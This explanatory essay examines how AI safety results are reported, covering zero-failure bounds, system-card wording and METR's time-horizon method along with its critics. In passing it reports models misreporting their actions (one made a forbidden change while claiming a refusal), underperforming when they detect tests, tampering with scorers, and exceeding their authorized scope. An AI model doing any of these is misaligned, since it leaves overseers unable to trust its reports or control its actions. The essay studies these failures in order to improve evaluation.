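AutoGLM 9B mostly avoided harm by tapping in the wrong place or producing an unusable command, which is why it looks about as safe as the two leading models in the first column. When Tang and colleagues took away the screenshots for some of the agents, the rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1% because the agents could no longer see what to press, and the rate of irrelevant actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Some of the irrelevant actions may have been sensible alternatives that the scoring didn't recognize, but giving credit for the 98 clearest cases did not change the ranking by safe actions.

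Suppose the system in outcome A took no relevant action as often as AutoGLM 9B did. Only about 57 of its 200 results would then involve a real choice. Even if the items were independent, the upper limit on the rate of unsafe choices would be 5.1%, just above the margin. The evaluator should therefore report how often the system reached a real choice and calculate the limit from those results only.

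Wang and colleagues found a similar case on AgentHarm. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of 18 models, although it had the second-lowest score on a test of difficult science questions. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets credit for safety. But Mistral-Nemo, the only model with a lower science score, was among the less safe models, so low capability does not guarantee a good safety score.

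An unrepresentative suite is harder to detect from the results. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The two suites therefore don't resemble ordinary use. They might still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check against. Without reason to think that a suite resembles deployment, a clean result puts no limit on how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

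The scorer can miss successes too. On one of Khurdi's items, Llama-3.3-70B made a forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while saying it had refused. A scorer that read only the agent's messages would have counted all 12 as safe refusals.

Models can also underperform when they detect a test, and no interval calculated from their scores allows for that.

### How system cards word an absence

The most recent system cards contain both flat and hedged claims. OpenAI's November card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), states that GPT-6.2 Sol "does not reach the High threshold" for AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Astra does. High is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has a separate section for the evaluations behind that threshold, so readers can at least find the tests behind the claim. Astra is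 also a rough positive control, because the assessment did identify the capability in this closely related model. But the threshold describes a level of ability, not a success rate, so there is no margin to compare with an upper limit. To judge the claim about Sol, readers need to know which scores would have led to the opposite conclusion.

OpenAI reversed the burden of proof for cybersecurity. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it wrote that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", where Critical is the level above High. Under this reversed null hypothesis, the developer assumes that the capability is present until the evidence excludes it, so weak evidence leads to more safeguards instead of fewer. OpenAI later concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

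The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, makes a claim that looks more like outcome A. In a test of whether a model exceeds its authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The sentence reporting these rates doesn't give the number of trials. A rate of 48% requires at least 21 trials, and if Astra also had 21, the upper limit for its rate would be 13%. Fisher's exact test on 0 of 21 against 10 of 21 gives a p-value of 0.0005, so even a test that small would be strong evidence that Astra exceeds its scope less often than Sol, but not that the behaviour is gone.

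OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns in its change log that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The card also includes details that a 0% result alone would lack. OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of alignment tests six days after releasing the model, and according to the change log, the revised section identifies which tests the company built after training. This helps readers judge whether a good score could come from practice on similar material. The card gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of attacks on the model's refusals, and half of those attacks came from a method that the company had not used to generate training data.

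When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", an earlier model. "Low" has no stated margin, and "similar" needs an equivalence test to support it. Anthropic then infers that Fable 5 will be similarly aligned because it is the same underlying model. The inference is reasonable, but it is not a measurement of Fable 5, the version that most people use.

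Comparing each model with its predecessor also allows slow drift. If five successive releases each score 2 points worse than the one before and pass as similar, the fifth is 10 points worse than the starting point. Mowshowitz raises a related objection to OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading and the challenge grows as models improve, so equal scores mean that developers are losing ground. Using a fixed margin for every release would prevent the drift but would not answer that objection.

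The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says more categorically that Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that "prevent it from performing certain tasks" in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Taken literally, this means that Fable 5.1 performs those tasks at a rate of zero, which no test can establish. Writing "in 0 of *n* attempts" would be just as brief and would let the reader calculate an upper limit on that rate.

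Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave the information about correlation needed to interpret it. Kaur proposes a template for reporting the unit of analysis, both counts, the correlation within clusters, an upper limit that allows for that correlation, and the procedure's success rate on a positive control. For outcome A, the entry could be two sentences long: "There were no successes in 200 items from 40 tasks, with one attempt each and no positive control. The 95% upper limit is 4.4% if the intraclass correlation is 0.5, and 7.2% if it is unknown."

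## Concluding that a capability is present: METR's time horizons

Showing that a system can do something at all can take far less data than showing that it cannot, because one real success may be enough. One success is not enough to show that the system succeeds at a stated rate or that its ability has reached a stated level. The best-known claims about level of ability are METR's estimates of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

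### What can fake a success, a rate or a level

To show that a system can do something at all, the evaluator has to rule out scoring errors and leaked answers. If a system fails all 200 items in a test but the scorer wrongly passes 2% of failures, there is a 98% chance of at least one false success. The evaluator should therefore read the successful attempt and reproduce it. A second success on the same item makes a lucky guess less likely, but a faulty scorer or a memorized answer would produce the same result. It is safer to reproduce the success on a new item that needs the same skill.

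Agents can also pass a test without doing the work, for example by tampering with the scoring program. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's staff look for such reward hacking by hand, with language models and with keyword searches. Several people then review the suspicious runs and change the scores if necessary.

An evaluator can claim that a success rate is at least some value only if the lower limit of the interval is above that value. In outcome B, 40 successes in 200 items give a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 15%, so the evaluator can claim a rate of at least 5%. A faulty scorer biases this estimate. If the true rate is 3% and the scorer wrongly passes 4% of failures, the measured rate will be about 6.9%, and running more items would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Leaked answers also inflate the rate, because success on familiar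 items is a poor guide to success on new ones.

A claim about how capable a system is also needs a difficulty scale and a statistical model that relates difficulty to success. If the evaluator overrates the difficulty of some items, the system will seem more capable than it is, even with a perfect scorer and no leaks.

### How METR turns successes into hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4's horizon, for example, is about four minutes.

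METR calls each problem a task and each group of similar problems a family, which correspond respectively to the invented suite's items and tasks. The January 2026 version of METR's suite has 228 items in 79 families, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The items take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR estimates a horizon in four steps.

1. Skilled professionals attempt each item against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the item's length. For 29% of the items there is no valid time, so METR uses an expert's estimate.
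2. The AI system attempts each item several times, typically eight, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from length.
4. METR repeats the fit on bootstrap samples of families, then items, then attempts, to get a 95% interval.

For an item of length *t*, the curve in step 3 is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as items get longer. The fit weights each item by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 items counts four times as much as a family of one.

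If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the predicted success rate is 98% for a one-minute item, 82% for a one-hour item and 30% for a 48-hour item. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), or 1.2 hours. The 50% and 80% horizons are both determined by *h* and β, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement.

A horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI system can run on its own. It also doesn't mean that the system has a 50% chance of succeeding on every item of that length. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the items between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

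### Why a few long items give such wide intervals

In December 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote in a January note for METR that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Two months later, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

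The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%, so the most informative items are those the system passes about half the time. Very short items add little once a system passes nearly all of them. For Opus 4.6, the informative items were the long ones, and the suite had only 19 longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least once and four reliably.

A rough calculation shows why 19 items give such a wide interval. With β = 0.6, the curve is so shallow near its midpoint that an error of 10 percentage points in the success rate changes the horizon by a factor of almost two. A success rate near 50% on 19 independent items has a standard error of 11.5 points, so the 95% interval would extend by a factor of about 4.5 in each direction. The actual interval for Opus 4.6 extends by a factor of 2.3 downwards, where shorter items help constrain the curve, and 5.5 upwards, because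 the suite has no items longer than 30 hours to limit the estimate from above.

A few items on one topic can also move the estimate. In *how to game the metr plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, the blogger shash42 pointed out that the original suite had only 14 items between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on items of one to two hours, yet METR put its horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed all six items between two and four hours, most of which were hacking challenges.

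Wide intervals weaken claims that a capability is present less than claims that it is absent. The interval for Opus 4.6 supports a claim that the model's time horizon was at least five hours, which depends only on the lower limit, but not a claim that it was still below 40 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite.

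Horizons at higher reliability are even harder to measure. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse items at each length, the same number of clean results that the rule of three requires for a 1% limit. The share of faulty items would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect system would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

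### What METR's own checks changed

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the fit. The software included regularization, a penalty that pulled β towards zero and made every curve too shallow. A capable model passes most items in the suite, so a shallower curve through the same results reaches 50% at a greater task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

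In a research note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry then tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. The table shows the effects for recent models.

| Source of uncertainty | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which items are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately |
| A different curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out public items | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Generally lower |
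| Noise in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower (range 0–60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (range 0–50%) |

Barry took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on items shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This made the results strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve was shallow because it had to fit a few failures on very easy items, and without them it could fall more steeply. A scorer that wrongly fails easy items can therefore lengthen a system's 50% horizon. The 80% horizon moved in the expected direction and almost doubled.

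Barry tried about ten alternatives to the standard curve, including some that allow for occasional failures on trivial items. He compared them by leaving out one family at a time and predicting its results. A logistic curve with the same β for every AI system predicted best, which suggests the data are too sparse to estimate a separate slope for each.

Comparing public and private items is a partial test for leaked answers. Removing the public items, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the five items from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 solved one of the five every time, though Opus 4.5 had never solved it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public items, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar optimization problems elsewhere. Barry concludes that the drop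 probably shows how much a few items can affect the estimate. The comparison alone could not distinguish a leak from a real skill that these items require.

Most of these changes leave the estimates within METR's published intervals. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the larger suite it switched to in January, and the new values were also generally within the old intervals.

### Whether equal steps in time are equal steps in difficulty

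METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 to 30 minutes is as hard as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's results for 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, a spline, that can rise at different speeds but never fall:

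log-odds of success = ability − β × *f*(log of human time)

All the systems share the function *f*, which converts human time into difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that *f* is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A system whose time horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

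Their second model uses item-response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, to estimate each item's difficulty and each system's ability together. It lets items of the same length differ in difficulty and allows for similarities within families. It also accounts for correlation between repeated attempts at the same item. The model that treats attempts as independent predicts that a system will get the same result on every attempt for about 60% of items, but the actual figure was 83%.

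Nguyen and Fithian compared the models by predicting results on families left out of the fit. On all 12 measures of accuracy, both new models did better than the standard logistic curve with a shared slope. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fall outside METR's original intervals. For the strongest systems, all three models give nearly the same curve. The reanalysis therefore changes the middle of the historical chart more than its recent end.

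When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability estimates from their second model, the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than that model's own horizon estimates did. METR's method may in effect be estimating general ability on the suite and expressing it in hours. If so, the horizons are still useful for ranking systems, but their values in hours are less literal than they look.

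### The dispute over 80% horizons

In an earlier reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) also used item-response theory but was more critical of METR's 80% horizons, arguing that the published values were about ten times too high. Items of the same length vary in difficulty, and when a system passes a typical item 80% of the time, hard items lower its average success rate more than easy items raise it. A system's 80% horizon is therefore shorter for randomly chosen items than for items of typical difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated the horizon at 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen items and 21 minutes for typical ones, while METR had reported about 15 minutes.

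METR's researchers replied that their curve already reflects this variation, because they fit it to every item of a given length, hard or easy. Moss accepted that it had been wrong to describe METR's figure as the one for typical items. A statistician who works with METR also built a Bayesian model, and its 80% horizons were about twice METR's, whereas Moss's were a tenth. He suggested that Moss's model treated errors in the experts' time estimates as real differences in difficulty. The two models' estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, so an 80% horizon is weak support for any claim that a system is reliable on items of a particular length.

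### Errors in the human times and the doubling time

METR's analysis treats each item's human time as exact, but the times are noisy. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some of the longest items probably look long partly by chance, just as the worst of 40 tasks looks worse than it is. Correcting for this would lower the estimated time horizons of the best models.

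*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), included the uncertainty in the human completion times throughout the calculation, which made the intervals for individual horizons 14% wider. This accounts for random errors, but the times could also all be too long or all be too short. If they were all off by as much as two people typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

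METR leaves out failed human attempts because, according to Kwa, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the item's difficulty. But if someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the item takes longer than six. When ErnestScribbler included the failures, the horizons rose by 28–47%. Barry's correction lowers the horizons, so it is unclear whether the published values are too high or too low.

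The doubling time, which measures how quickly horizons grow, changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that scales every human time by the same factor cancels out. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but horizons would still take as long to double.

An error distorts the trend only if it changes with item length. Kwa notes that the lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the longest times were too high by a factor of two and the shortest were right, the true number of doublings would be 12, and the doubling time would rise by only about 8%. The same error would matter more over a short period. If it arose within a single year that seemed to contain three doublings, the true number would be two, and the doubling time would be six months instead of four.

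This matters for claims that progress has recently accelerated. By one estimate in the discussion of Moss's post, only about 5 of the 30 longest items had measured human times. Kwa reports a colleague's warning that a systematic error in the times for the other items could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder items to stronger people. Their times would then understate the difficulty of long items, and the doubling time would change. The public data aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

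A robust doubling time also describes only past growth. The long-run trend from 2019 was one doubling every six to seven months, but Moss estimated 4.3 months from the newer data, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Moss then fitted four growth patterns but could not distinguish between them using the data. The horizon would reach one month in September 2028 on average if growth is steadily exponential, and in November 2027 if it accelerates.

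### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The results cover the abilities that matter most for automating AI research, which, according to the second half of the title, "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended work and items that should take people far longer than the old ones.

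*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It relays these figures from The Information. No item in the old suite was longer than 30 hours, so METR would have needed new items to support a claim about a 40-hour week.

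Models did much worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can check most of the work in the time-horizon suite, and developers can train models directly on such tasks. The suite therefore supports only the claim that models can do about a week of well-specified, checkable work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and well-known sceptic of rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

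Longer items bring new problems. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty might rise unusually slowly or quickly beyond one day, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, and that checks on a straight-line model would not reveal this. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts whether the time a human needs still measures difficulty for tasks that long. A team can divide a month-long software project into parts, whereas debugging a failing test has to be done by one person. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour pieces might therefore make progress on projects of any size. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed instead measuring how long a large team would need.

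### Critics' objections and METR's replies

Several critics argue that developers can train models for the test. The paper describing HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer items, lists what each item is about, and shash42 notes that a developer could buy or generate training data on the same topics. Developers might do this without intending to cheat, because cybersecurity and machine learning are commercially valuable. Barry's check on private items doesn't answer this objection, since a model can be trained on a topic without being shown the exact item.

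shash42 also suspected that the logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied that many other curves give the same trend, including a deliberately crude straight line. Barry's comparison supports the reply as far as individual horizons are concerned, because the alternatives changed the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of only about 1.5. But shash42 could also recover the trend from each model's overall accuracy and the lengths of the items, without knowing which items it had passed. The horizon therefore adds little information about the rate of progress beyond ordinary accuracy. Its main advantage is that hours are easier to interpret.

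Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, makes a more general criticism, objecting to guessed completion times, unrealistic items and developers' heavy training on similar work. METR has answered some critics by pointing to similar exponential trends in other fields. In a later reply on Transformer, Witkin argues that the benchmarks behind those trends share the same faults, so their agreement is weak evidence. This is the same clustering problem, but among benchmarks rather than items.

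METR concedes much of this, saying that its items are "cleaner" than real work and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Kwa adds that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that people can't necessarily delegate work as long as a model's 50% horizon. He still defends the paper's main result, the long-run trend on software and research tasks. Neither side's argument supports using a single model's horizon as a precise threshold in a safety policy.

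A different critic thinks METR understates progress. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a fixed 50% or 80% threshold may be unfair because people also fail long items. It measures the longest items on which a model is more reliable than METR's human participants, and finds that their length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Kwa's point about irrelevant human failures applies here too, because the comparison favors the models if people gave up on long items for reasons other than difficulty. The doubling time therefore depends on how a horizon is defined, though it is robust to errors in the data.

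Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no scale of AI capability has equal units like degrees Celsius, so a claim that capability is growing exponentially has no clear meaning. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is an example of unequal units on METR's own scale. They suggest showing a system's estimated success rate at several fixed lengths, such as 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours, alongside its horizon. Readers can then see whether a longer horizon came with a real improvement at each length.
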